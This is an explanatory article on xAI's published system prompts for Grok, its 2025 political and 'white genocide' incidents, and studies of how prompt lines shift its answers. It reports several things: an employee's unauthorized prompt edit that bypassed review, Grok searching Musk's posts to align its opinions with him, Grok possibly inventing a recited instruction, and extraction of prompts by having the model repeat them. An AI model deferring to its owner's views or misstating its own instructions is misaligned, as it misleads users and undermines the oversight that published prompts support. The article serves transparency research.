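# xAI's First Published System Prompt for Grok 4 (July 2025)

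## Why does xAI publish Grok's system prompts?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. People use it on grok.com, in phone apps and on X, the social network xAI owns, where the account @grok replies to posts that mention it. On 9 July 2025 xAI launched a new model, Grok 4. xAI posted the model's written instructions in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Under the instructions about politics, Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and it could ignore a user who demanded a partisan answer.

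Most AI companies don't publish their system prompts. xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after somebody changed the chatbot's instructions and it started lecturing people about South African racial politics when they had asked about baseball. The company said it hoped that publishing the prompts would strengthen trust in Grok.

### What a system prompt does

A system prompt is the set of written instructions from the developer that a chatbot receives before the user's message. It is mostly ordinary prose, and the user normally never sees it. Developers build their models to give it priority over whatever the user types. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content, under which the model should refuse a user's request for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach.

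The position of an instruction measurably affects a model's output. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six wrote more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt. However, models do not always follow their instructions, and they often fail to follow complicated ones in long conversations.

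Training, the other way to shape a chatbot, is much slower than editing its system prompt. *Make The Prompt Public*, a May 2025 commentary from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, describes the usual steps. A company writes down the values it wants, and people and AI systems turn that document into thousands of questions with good and bad answers. Training on these changes the model itself, often over weeks or months. To edit the system prompt, the company only changes a text file and leaves the model as it was. The service puts the new text at the start of the next conversation, and the chatbot follows it from the first answer.

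That is why a chatbot's answers can change within minutes. It is also why a careless edit does so much damage, since the new sentence comes before every question, including unrelated ones.

### February 2025: the line about Musk and Trump

Within days of the release of Grok 3, Grok 4's predecessor, users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." VentureBeat reported that an X user known as "Wyatt Walls" posted screenshots of it.

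Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who led its engineering, confirmed that the line was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports his explanation that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review.

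Babuschkin treated the affair as a success for openness, writing that the system was working as it should and that he was glad xAI was keeping the prompts open. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces another of his posts, since deleted, in which he wrote, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", and added that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do.

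At this point, Grok's prompts were "open" only in a fairly weak sense. xAI had no public repository of them, and users read the text by getting the running model to repeat it. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) noted that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was only to keep the text from slipping into ordinary answers by accident. Even if so, users still had to trust that the chatbot had recited its instructions correctly.

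xAI does seem to have removed the line. Euronews's fact-checkers tested Grok afterwards, and Jones (2025), in *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*, reports that it now answered "Elon Musk" without hedging when they asked for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. That change in behaviour is better evidence than Grok's own assurance, which Jones also quotes, that it had no such instruction any more.

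(Some later accounts misdate the episode. A table by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, puts it in February 2024, and the AI Futures Project's commentary says "last year". Nolan's report appeared on 24 February 2025, and Grok 3 did not exist a year earlier.)

### May 2025: "white genocide"

The second, far more visible episode began on Wednesday 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 AM Pacific time, when somebody modified the system prompt of the @grok bot on X. For several hours that day, the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that journalists, courts and human rights groups widely dispute, in reply to unrelated questions. When a baseball podcast asked for the shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics, the bot provided them and then added a passage on attacks on white farmers. Newsday (2025) reported that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck received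 a similar reply after posting a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?"

Outside researchers suspected the system prompt before xAI said anything. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta argued that a subtler change to the model would have taken much longer to make and would have affected only questions to which South Africa was relevant. Grok was ignoring the questions altogether, as one would expect if someone had simply inserted a block of text before them. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also suspected the system prompt, though he thought a botched round of extra training was possible too.

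xAI's statement, posted late on Thursday 15 May in California (16 May by universal time), bore Guzdial out. VentureBeat printed it in full. An "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies and values, and whoever made it had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes. The statement did not name the person, or even say outright that it was an employee. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* pointed out that Grok had corrected a post about murdered white farmers that Musk had shared the day before. It added that there was no proof of his involvement.

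xAI also did not quote the modification. A supposed text is in circulation, which Grok recited to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci. In that version, Grok had to treat the "white genocide" narrative as real "even if the query is unrelated." This wording would neatly explain the replies, but Grok may have made it up, as the AI Futures Project conceded in a footnote. Grok had just posted hours of off-topic replies and could have invented an instruction to fit them.

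The statement ended with three promises:

1. **Publication.** "Starting now, we are publishing our Grok system prompts openly on GitHub." Anyone could read them there and comment on each change that xAI made to a prompt.
2. **Checks on employees.** xAI would add "additional checks and measures" so that its employees "can't modify the prompt without review."
3. **Monitoring.** A team would work around the clock to respond to incidents with Grok's answers that automated systems had missed.

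The first promise covers every change to the prompt, which is ambitious because engineers can edit the file in minutes. It sets no deadline for publishing, so a change might reach GitHub before it reached users, or a week after. The public could comment on a change but could not stop it.

### What xAI put on GitHub

The repository, xai-org/grok-prompts, began with four files, each for a different product. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site, preserves their text as of 16 May. The files' instructions on contested subjects differed a good deal.

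| File | Product | Instructions on contested subjects |
|---|---|---|
| `grok3_official0330_p1.j2` | Grok 3 chat assistant | None |
| `default_deepsearch_final_summarizer_prompt.j2` | DeepSearch, which searches the web repeatedly and writes a report | Hedge on sensitive topics; be "diplomatic and empathetic to all sides" |
| `grok_analyze_button.j2` | The button on X that explains a post | Challenge mainstream narratives "if necessary", stay objective, prefer peer-reviewed research |
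| `ask_grok_summarizer.j2` | The @grok bot | Be "balanced and neutral"; be "extremely skeptical" |

The line in the last file got the most attention: "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The next sentence told the bot to stick to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality". Other instructions told it to treat its source material as results from a first-pass internet search, which "are NOT your beliefs", and to express uncertainty when unsure. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, The Verge's report from that week, quotes the same wording, as does Newsday, so the Chinese copy is reliable on this point.

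Overall, the file's instructions call for neutrality and caution, but the only sources they single out for distrust are mainstream authority and the media. There is no similar warning about popular accounts on X, for example. The Grok 4 prompt of July has a related instruction about media bias, although it is for a different product. The Grok 3 chat assistant's file had been almost entirely about product features, subscription plans and memory settings.

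It is hard to tell whether the skeptical line did any harm in May. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and attributed the number to "mainstream" sources. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested this might be a side effect of the unauthorized modification. According to Grok, that modification also called for skepticism of mainstream narratives. The published line could explain the answer equally well. By 21 May Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources.

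The files also left gaps. They are templates with blanks that xAI's software fills in when a conversation starts. Some blanks are harmless, such as the date, but the chat assistant's file has one named `dynamic_prompt`, and the file doesn't show what goes into it. The @grok file covers only the last stage of a longer process, when the bot turns a finished analysis of the post into a reply of up to 750 characters. None of the four files is recognizably the prompt for the stage that writes the analysis. Readers in May 2025 could therefore see a good part of what xAI told Grok, but they couldn't be sure it was everything.

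### Anthropic had done it earlier

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Claude nine months before xAI published Grok's, so Neowin (2025) was wrong to report that xAI was the first frontier AI company to make such prompts public. Willison (2024) recorded in *Anthropic Release Notes* on 26 August 2024 that Anthropic had added the system prompts of three Claude models to its documentation and promised to keep them up to date. Anthropic's Alex Albert said the company would log changes to the default prompts on Claude's website and in its mobile apps. Anthropic had also shared Claude 3's prompt once before, in March 2024.

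Anthropic's disclosure was also incomplete. It did not cover the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products, or the descriptions of the tools that Claude can use. But Anthropic had published more than xAI. On 2 July 2025, a week before the launch of Grok 4, Neumann and colleagues collected nine official prompts from Anthropic, averaging 11,714 characters, and four from xAI, averaging 3,212.

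The rest of the industry was well behind xAI and Anthropic. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no transparency about system prompts at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. xAI deserves credit for publishing its prompts before most of the industry, although it did so later than Anthropic and only after a scandal prompted it.

### Reactions to the promise

Commentators mostly liked the idea but questioned whether xAI would keep publishing the prompts. In Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Casey Newton called publication "a welcome step forward, if the company sticks with it". Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, had just drafted a call for public system prompts with a version history when xAI made its announcement. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, she wrote that publication could be a good thing or "transparency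 theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon".

The AI Futures Project was more supportive. It argued that a rogue employee or impulsive chief executive who wants to bias a chatbot will change the system prompt because that is the quickest way, and that nobody can do this secretly if the prompt is public. This safeguard fails if a company publishes one prompt and runs another, which by July was no longer a hypothetical worry with Grok. The project's answer was that companies could also lie about car emissions or calories, but regulators, investors and journalists mostly keep them honest. It wanted legal protection for whistleblowers as a backstop.

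Even an accurate repository of prompts would miss some kinds of steering. A company that wanted to shift opinion gradually could do so through training, which the prompts would not show. The AI Futures Project therefore wanted companies to publish their statements of intended values too, as OpenAI and Anthropic more or less did. The Decoder found that by 13 April 2025 Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X and instead called the question inconclusive. xAI said the prompt had not changed, but The Decoder suspected that the company was using some other means of control. When someone asked for openness about those means as well, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

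## What did the Grok 4 prompt say about political questions?

Only two of the 21 bullet points in the text of the Grok 4 prompt directly concern political answers. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, obtained that text on the night of 10–11 July 2025 by getting the model to repeat its instructions.

The prompt opens with "You are Grok 4 built by xAI" and lists things Grok can do, such as analyzing posts on X and reading uploaded PDFs. Ten bullet points cover xAI's products, largely to stop Grok from inventing prices. In others, xAI encourages Grok to use tables for comparisons, search X deeply, and explain how it reached its answers to mathematics problems. At the end, xAI asks Grok not to mention the guidelines unless the user explicitly asks for them.

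The Grok 4 prompt contains two instructions on political questions. The first is that when a controversial question requires a search, Grok should look for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" and assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased." The second is that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated."

Some later copies of the prompt also contain a line that lets Grok ignore a user's attempt to force a particular format or a partisan answer to a subjective political question. Willison's copy does not have this line.

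### The edit of 6 July

xAI first used the media line and the "politically incorrect" line with Grok 3. It added both to that model's published prompt on Sunday 6 July, three days before Grok 4 came out. PolitiFact places the edit on the 4 July holiday weekend, when Musk was telling users that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* also has the "politically incorrect" instruction in place by 6 July. Fortune's report, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, gives Monday 7 July, on the word of Lucas Hansen of the AI nonprofit CivAI. The earlier date is probably right.

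Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, quotes the Grok 3 version of the media line, which applied to any question that needed analysis of "current events, subjective claims, or statistics". A question about last month's unemployment rate could have triggered it. It also came with the remark "No need to repeat this to the user." For Grok 4, xAI narrowed the trigger to controversial questions that require a search and dropped the remark.

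xAI's May instruction to the @grok bot, not to defer blindly to the media, had left the bot to judge each source for itself. The July wording decides the matter in advance, at least for opinions. Hansen considered the July update more aggressive than the earlier one. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and had objected to its use of Rolling Stone and Media Matters, so the purpose of the media line isn't hard to guess, although Quiroz-Gutierrez found it unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

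On 8 July, after the @grok bot published a series of antisemitic posts, xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the Grok 3 prompt. Social Media Today said xAI was scaling back the "political correctness updates" to see what had gone wrong. Willison guessed that the two new lines caused the problem, though xAI later blamed other instructions.

The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) pointed out on 11 July that xAI had removed the permission from Grok 3's prompt but that Grok 4's still contained it. If xAI thought the sentence was dangerous enough to delete on Tuesday, it should not have launched a model with it on Wednesday. Perhaps nobody at xAI compared the two prompts.

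### Which wording was in force?

Willison's copy of the prompt looks accurate, though Grok could have made mistakes when it repeated its instructions to him. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) includes a Grok 4 prompt taken from xAI's GitHub repository, and its media and "politically incorrect" lines match Willison's word for word.

Willison's copy, which he posted on GitHub under the username simonw (2025), lacks the specification of Grok's tools, as a commenter there noticed. This doesn't explain the missing format line. In fuller copies, the format line comes before the closing instruction not to mention the guidelines, and the tools come after it. Willison's text runs up to that closing instruction, so if the format line had been in the prompt, Grok would have had to skip it.

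In a copy dated 13 July, Grok must now assume that subjective viewpoints from "media and X users" are biased, and politically incorrect claims now need "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The copy also includes the format line and a new instruction about questions on Grok's own identity.

It would be natural to conclude that xAI tightened the prompt between 11 and 13 July, but the other copies complicate this:

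| Copy of the Grok 4 prompt | Whose opinions Grok should assume are biased | Support needed for politically incorrect claims | Format line |
|---|---|---|---|
| simonw, 11 July 2025 | Media | "well substantiated" | No |
| Copy dated 13 July 2025 | Media and X users | Empirical evidence, not anecdotes | Yes |
| Kröger and Barkett, printed September 2025 | Media | "well substantiated" | Yes |
| pre63, last active 9 December 2025 | Media | "well substantiated" | No |

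Kröger and Barkett do not say when they copied their text, but it was probably after 13 July. Its identity instruction ends with "even when asked", which xAI added after it first wrote the instruction and which is missing from the 13 July copy. But the media line is back to its original form, so xAI either tightened the wording and then loosened it again, or kept different versions for different services. The copy from pre63, another GitHub user, has the oldest wording, below a long block of safety rules. Its date shows only when the page was last active, so the text could be months older.

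The published Grok 4 prompt is in a file called `grok4_system_turn_prompt_v8.j2`. Willison (2025) linked to a commit that updated this file with the identity instruction in a post of 15 July. The file therefore existed before that commit, and it was probably public by 13 July, since the copy from that date already contains the instruction. The commit that first added the file would show what xAI published at launch, but neither Willison nor The Decoder identified it, so the file's original wording is uncertain. The nearest evidence for launch day is Willison's copy from a day or two later, which suggests that the format line was not yet in force.

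### The media line

The instruction about media bias is narrower than some of the coverage implied, because it applies to "subjective viewpoints" and not to reported facts. If a newspaper reports that the economy grew by 2% and its editorial board credits the president, Grok should treat the board's view as biased but has no reason to doubt the 2% figure. A biased view can still be true, and Grok may pass it on, preferably identified as an opinion.

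There is a reasonable case for such an instruction. A chatbot that searches the web finds a lot of commentary, much of it from a few large outlets, and can easily repeat a columnist's opinion as settled fact. Telling it to search more widely and to treat opinion as opinion could make that less likely.

xAI told Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased, but the same advice applies to everyone's opinions. Think tanks, politicians, companies and lobby groups also publish subjective viewpoints, and the instruction doesn't cover them. Around the time of the 6 July edit, a user reported that Grok had said electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the answer also mentioned "needed reforms like Project 2025". Because Heritage is not a media outlet, the instruction gave Grok no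 reason to discount its views, while an editorial arguing the opposite would have counted as biased. The 13 July copy closes part of this gap by adding X users.

Experimental evidence from another Grok product suggests that a one-sided instruction about sources can tilt answers. xAI's published prompt for the "Explain this post" button on X includes a request for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is slang for unapologetically blunt). In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts through that prompt five times each, using a later model, Grok 4.1 Fast. Each run produced three sentences of context, and another company's model classified each sentence as for, against or neutral on abortion.

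Grok supported the post's position in 35% of its sentences for pro-choice posts and in a majority for pro-life posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated the gap at 24 percentage points. They then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. The guideline about mainstream narratives accounted for most of the gap, though it doesn't mention abortion, and without it the gap was no longer statistically significant.

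The media line is milder, since assuming that an opinion is biased is less than challenging a narrative, and I would expect it to have a smaller effect. But the experiment suggests that the line could still be harmful even though it names no party or policy.

The other half of the instruction, about finding sources for "all parties/stakeholders", could be criticised as false balance. It suits a dispute about values, such as how high taxes should be, better than a question like "Do vaccines cause autism?", which is controversial among the public but not among researchers. On that question, a search for every party's sources will turn up people who are wrong. In xAI's defence, the instruction governs what Grok looks for and doesn't require it to give each side equal space or credence. Grok could collect all the sources and still conclude that the evidence supports one side, though xAI left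 that judgement to the model.

### The "politically incorrect" line

Chatbots sometimes hedge a well-supported finding with disclaimers because it might offend somebody. An instruction to state such findings plainly is defensible, and xAI limited its instruction to claims that are well substantiated. Read literally, the instruction does not permit slurs or conspiracy theories.

Read literally, though, the instruction is nearly redundant, because a truth-seeking chatbot should make a well-substantiated claim whether or not it is politically incorrect. The phrase "politically incorrect" hints at which claims xAI has in mind, since Americans mostly use it for remarks that offend progressives rather than conservatives. People also like to apply the label to their own prejudices, and a language model's training data includes a great deal of that writing. The phrase may therefore push the model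 towards that style of answer as well as towards a standard of evidence.

The condition is also weak because xAI did not define "well substantiated", and a long thread on X with a few statistics can look substantiated. The 13 July wording is an improvement because it rules out supporting a claim merely by noticing a pattern and saying everyone knows it is true. But xAI still didn't specify how good the empirical evidence has to be.

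### The format line

If a user asks a "subjective political question forcing a certain format or partisan response", the prompt allows Grok to ignore "those user-imposed restrictions" and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

The word "may" allows Grok to drop the user's restriction but doesn't require it to. The line doesn't call for a refusal either, since Grok is still supposed to pursue a viewpoint. Under this line, Grok can answer the question at greater length than the user wanted, so *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), a test of political values in chatbots, is wrong to quote it as an example of system prompts that "prevent answering overtly political questions".

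The argument for this line is that forced formats produce bad answers. If a user demands a one-word answer on abortion or immigration, the result is a slogan, and a screenshot of it then circulates as the chatbot's official position. Letting Grok explain its answer is fairer to the subject and less embarrassing for xAI.

Users lose some control in exchange. A student practising for a debate may want a one-sided speech for the Democrats, which is a legitimate request for a "partisan response", but the format line would let Grok write a balanced essay instead. The line also depends on the words "subjective" and "political", which xAI left undefined. "Did Joe Biden win the 2020 election? Yes or no" is a political question with a forced format, but it isn't subjective, so Grok should answer "Yes". A model that mistook it for a subjective question might hedge when it shouldn't.

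"Non-partisan" has a similar problem, because the developer decides what replaces the user's restriction. A partisan developer could use the same permission to override the user. Kröger and Barkett, for example, wrote a conservative Christian version of the Grok 4 prompt to test whether outsiders could detect a change to a system prompt from a chatbot's answers alone. Their format line still let Grok ignore the user's restrictions, but it then had to pursue a viewpoint that "respects traditional family values, limited government, and faith-based perspectives".

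The test compared the average meaning of Grok's answers to five general questions under each version of the prompt. It detected all 37 cases in which the prompt had changed and raised no false alarms in the 13 cases without a change. Because several lines had changed at once, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the format line, but someone without access to the prompt could probably detect a rewrite of this kind.

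### One question, two versions

Suppose a user asks Grok 4, "Which US party is worse for the economy? Answer in one word."

The media line applies only if Grok decides that the question requires a search. If it does, Grok should find sources sympathetic to each party, as well as others with a stake in the answer, and treat newspaper editorials as biased. Figures for growth, jobs and debt are not viewpoints, so Grok can use them from any source. The "politically incorrect" line adds little, since criticizing either party isn't obviously politically incorrect. At most, it means Grok shouldn't avoid naming a party if the evidence is good.

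Whether the format line applies depends on whether the question is subjective. Job growth under each president is a matter of record. "Worse" is not, because it depends on how much one cares about inflation, wages or debt, and on how much credit a president deserves for any of them. Grok could reasonably treat the question as subjective, and then the two versions of the prompt allow different things:

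| Possible answer | Willison's copy, 10–11 July | Copy dated 13 July |
|---|---|---|
| "Democrats" or "Republicans" | Allowed, if well supported | Allowed, if well supported |
| "Neither" or "Depends" | Allowed | Allowed |
| Several sentences comparing the parties' records | No express permission to exceed one word | Expressly allowed |
| Refusal to answer | Not called for | Not called for |

The 13 July version adds an option and removes none. Grok could answer this question with "Neither" for one user and three paragraphs on inflation and debt for another, and both answers would follow xAI's instructions.

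## How did Grok 4 answer political questions under this prompt?

Soon after the launch, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinion before answering a political question. They could see this because Grok 4 displays a log of its reasoning and searches above its answer.

Willison (2025) wrote in *Grok* on 11 July that he had bought a SuperGrok subscription to check the reports and had reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict ..." In the log, Grok stated that it had no personal opinions and that a search might help because the topic was controversial. It searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict, then searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", which returns only posts from Musk's account. The searches found 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

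TechCrunch saw the same thing when it asked Grok about US immigration, and the log included the line "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration." The Decoder, which reported TechCrunch's test, also described searches for Musk's views on abortion and the First Amendment. Grok did not search for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

The oddest case comes from an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. When asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok checked the polls and then Musk's latest posts, where it found nothing about the election. It then guessed at his view, and wrote that the Democratic candidate Zohran Mamdani's plans, such as a $30 minimum wage, "could conflict with Elon's vision".

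Grok did not do this every time. In AFP's tests, it left Musk out of most answers. When one X user asked Willison's question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". The examples show that the behaviour was real and easy to reproduce, but not how common it was, because nobody in these reports counted how often each kind of search occurred.

### Why did Grok look up Musk?

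The prompt Willison obtained does not mention Musk. Willison also asked Grok for the full instructions for its search tool, and those do not mention Musk either. Grok could have left something out, though it recited its prompt readily.

Willison's best guess was that Grok inferred whose views to consult. The prompt's first line says that xAI built Grok, and Grok learned in training that Musk owns xAI. Under this explanation, when a user asks for an opinion and Grok's reasoning concludes that it has none, it looks for Musk's. Willison thought there was a good chance that xAI hadn't intended this.

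A rival explanation does involve the political instructions. xAI told Grok to find sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions. In the Tildes forum thread *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions*, the commenter balooga suggested that Grok sometimes took "stakeholders" to include people with a stake in xAI, of whom Musk is the most prominent. Another commenter suspected that the instruction was xAI's way of aligning Grok with Musk without naming him.

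The instruction probably prompted some of the searching. In the log that ended in "Palestine", Grok wrote that its "guidelines suggest searching for diverse sources" just before searching for its own past statements. But the stakeholder theory doesn't explain well where Grok looked. The obvious parties to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict are Israelis and Palestinians, and searching only Musk's account is a poor way to find their views.

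Willison's second test also counts against this explanation. He changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support" and kept the rest of the question the same. Grok then ran three web searches and two X searches and wrote a long answer with a table of the arguments for each side. The topic was equally controversial in both versions, so the stakeholder instruction applied equally to both. Only the first version asked for Grok's own opinion, which is the difference that matters in Willison's theory. Two questions are weak evidence, since Grok can respond differently to the same words, but xAI's own explanation a few days later was nearly identical to his.

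Grok gave a long answer when asked for one word, although the format line was apparently not yet in the prompt. So when a later version of Grok 4 refuses to give a one-word answer, that line is not necessarily the cause.

### xAI's corrections, 12–15 July

xAI responded with a note and two new instructions. It put the instructions in the prompts of different products, which is easy to miss in the coverage.

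The note appeared by 13 July as a developer's comment in the prompt. According to The Decoder, xAI wrote that Grok should not automatically form its preferences on subjective questions from the public statements of its developers, particularly Musk. xAI added that doing so was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works." xAI thus conceded that the behavior came from the model itself, so changing the prompt could at best suppress it.

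xAI added the first new instruction to the Grok 4 prompt by 13 July. When a question concerns Grok's own "identity, behavior, or preferences", Grok should distrust what others have written about it, rely on its own knowledge and values, and avoid searching the web or X. Willison (2025) linked this instruction to a different problem, which xAI described on 15 July. When users asked Grok for its surname, it searched the web because it doesn't have one, and picked up a meme about the antisemitic posts of 8 July, in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

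The identity line also covers "Who do you support?", because that is a question about Grok's preferences. But a ban on searching is a rather crude remedy for deference to Musk. Grok presumably learned about Musk's opinions in training and could follow them without searching, which would make the deference harder to detect because users would see no search in the log. The ban later came to apply even when a user asks for a search, so users may be unable to have Grok look up criticism of itself.

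xAI announced the second instruction on 15 July. It explained that when users asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinion, and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". Grok's responses now had to "stem from your independent analysis" and not from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". This is the better instruction, since it forbids the deference itself, whether Grok searches for Musk's views or remembers them. The mention of "past Grok" also deals with the search that produced "Palestine".

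However, Neumann and colleagues list the independent-analysis line among the changes to the @grok bot's prompt, while Willison had found the problem in the Grok 4 chat assistant. The copy of the Grok 4 prompt that Kröger and Barkett printed in September has the identity line but not the independent-analysis line. xAI seems to have given its most direct instruction against copying Musk to the bot on X, and for Grok 4 on grok.com to have relied on the search ban and the promised fix to the model.

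It is unclear whether any of this worked. The Decoder reported xAI's claim that Grok 4 was no longer searching for Musk's views, but the article doesn't mention any test of it. Willison added xAI's statement to his post but did not report trying his question again.

### The New York Times analysis

In September 2025 the New York Times published a broader study of Grok's politics, *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*. It drew on thousands of answers, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The Decoder reported that the journalists took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API. They preceded the questions with the system prompts that xAI had used at various dates, to recreate older versions of the chatbot.

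The Times studied the public Grok on X, so its results concern the @grok bot's prompts, not the Grok 4 prompt on grok.com. Neither The Decoder nor Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* names the model that produced the answers. The Heise article also includes the result for the days after the antisemitic posts.

| Date (2025) | State of the @grok bot's prompt | Reported answers |
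|---|---|---|
| 16 May | First published version | Would not say whether left or right had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | Told to be "politically incorrect" | The left "has been associated with more violent incidents" |
| 8 July and just after | First update after the antisemitic posts | Sharp shift to the left; "potentially infinite" genders |
| 11 July | Told to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly | To the right of May on more than half the questions; only two genders |
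| 15 July | Earlier prompt restored, again allowing "politically incorrect" answers | No overall result reported |

In June, before it gave these answers about violence, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk objected and promised a fix. The July answer compares incidents rather than deaths, so Grok could name the other side without withdrawing its earlier claim.

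Under the instruction to be "politically incorrect", Grok's answers shifted to the right most strongly on government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, and Heise reports that its answers on social issues moved further left.

The change of 15 July was a reversal only in that xAI returned to an older prompt, which was hardly left-wing. The date of the change is uncertain. Neumann and colleagues report that xAI restored the permission for politically incorrect answers in a commit of 12 July. The Times may have based its date of 15 July on the prompt running on X, or it may have meant a different edit.

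This is the best evidence that xAI's prompts changed Grok's political answers. If the reporters used the same model throughout, its training cannot explain why the answers changed from one prompt to the next. They also tested what The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok", a product for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, which suggests that most of the slant at that time came from the instructions.

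The recreation used 41 standard questions and left out the thread the bot is given when it replies on X. It also depended on having the right prompts, and the published ones did not always match those in use. It could not isolate the effect of a single sentence, because xAI often changed several at once. The results make it plausible that the similar lines in the Grok 4 prompt had a similar effect, but the Times did not test that.

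### Comparisons with other chatbots

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compared seven chatbots in autumn 2025, including two built for conservative audiences. The researchers gave each one the 62-question Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. They asked each question in a new chat, regenerated the response three times and used the most common answer. They took their wording from a 2024 study by David Rozado to compare their results with his.

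Grok was the only mainstream chatbot that had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass since Rozado's tests. On Pew's quiz, however, it was classified as an "establishment liberal". Brookings treats the disagreement partly as a warning about political quizzes, which reduce many separate opinions to one or two scores.

Another problem is that the researchers told every chatbot to "answer with one of the options above" and repeated the demand if it refused. The prompt's format line allows Grok to ignore this sort of restriction. Such a quiz therefore records what Grok says when a user overrides its preferred way of answering, if it has one.

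Brookings attributes Grok's shift mainly to fine-tuning, or extra training of an existing model. It cites a user who asked Grok in July 2025 for the biggest threat to Western civilization. Grok named misinformation and disinformation, Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day Grok named low fertility instead. But an overnight fix looks much more like a new prompt. Fine-tuning better explains the change since 2024, because xAI had replaced the model. The quizzes cannot separate the effects of training and the prompt, since the researchers used Grok as xAI served it to paying customers, with both combined.

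*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) had people judge AI models' answers instead of using quizzes. Its 7,434 participants rated 1,600 responses to 200 prompts sourced from Reddit users. Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok, whose lean varied by issue. That fits the Times's split between economic and social questions, so a single average score for Grok's politics would be misleading. The ratings don't show whether xAI's instructions or its training caused the pattern.

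### Prompt or training?

To isolate the effect of a prompt, researchers have to change it and keep the model fixed. Kröger and Barkett did this with Grok 4, and their test reliably distinguished the real prompt from their conservative Christian rewrite. This shows that a different prompt can change Grok 4's answers to general political questions. It does not measure the political lean of xAI's own wording, and the method is so sensitive that in earlier work it detected even typing errors in a prompt. A more useful experiment would compare Grok 4's answers under the published prompt with its answers under the same prompt without the political lines. Tsirtsis and colleagues made that kind of comparison, but for the "Explain this post" button and a later model.

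Another approach is to compare the same model on the web, where xAI adds its instructions, and through the API. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. The claim, based on Frank Salter's writings, is that ethnic groups are extended families and that migration threatens their genetic interests. Mainstream evolutionary biologists reject it.

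In late October 2025, Grok 4 on the web gave the claim between 10 and 92 points, averaging 33. By 8–11 November, its scores had settled at about 71. Through the API, the average was 24.8 in both periods. On 7 November, Musk had shared a post citing xAI sources about an update to Grok's system prompts.

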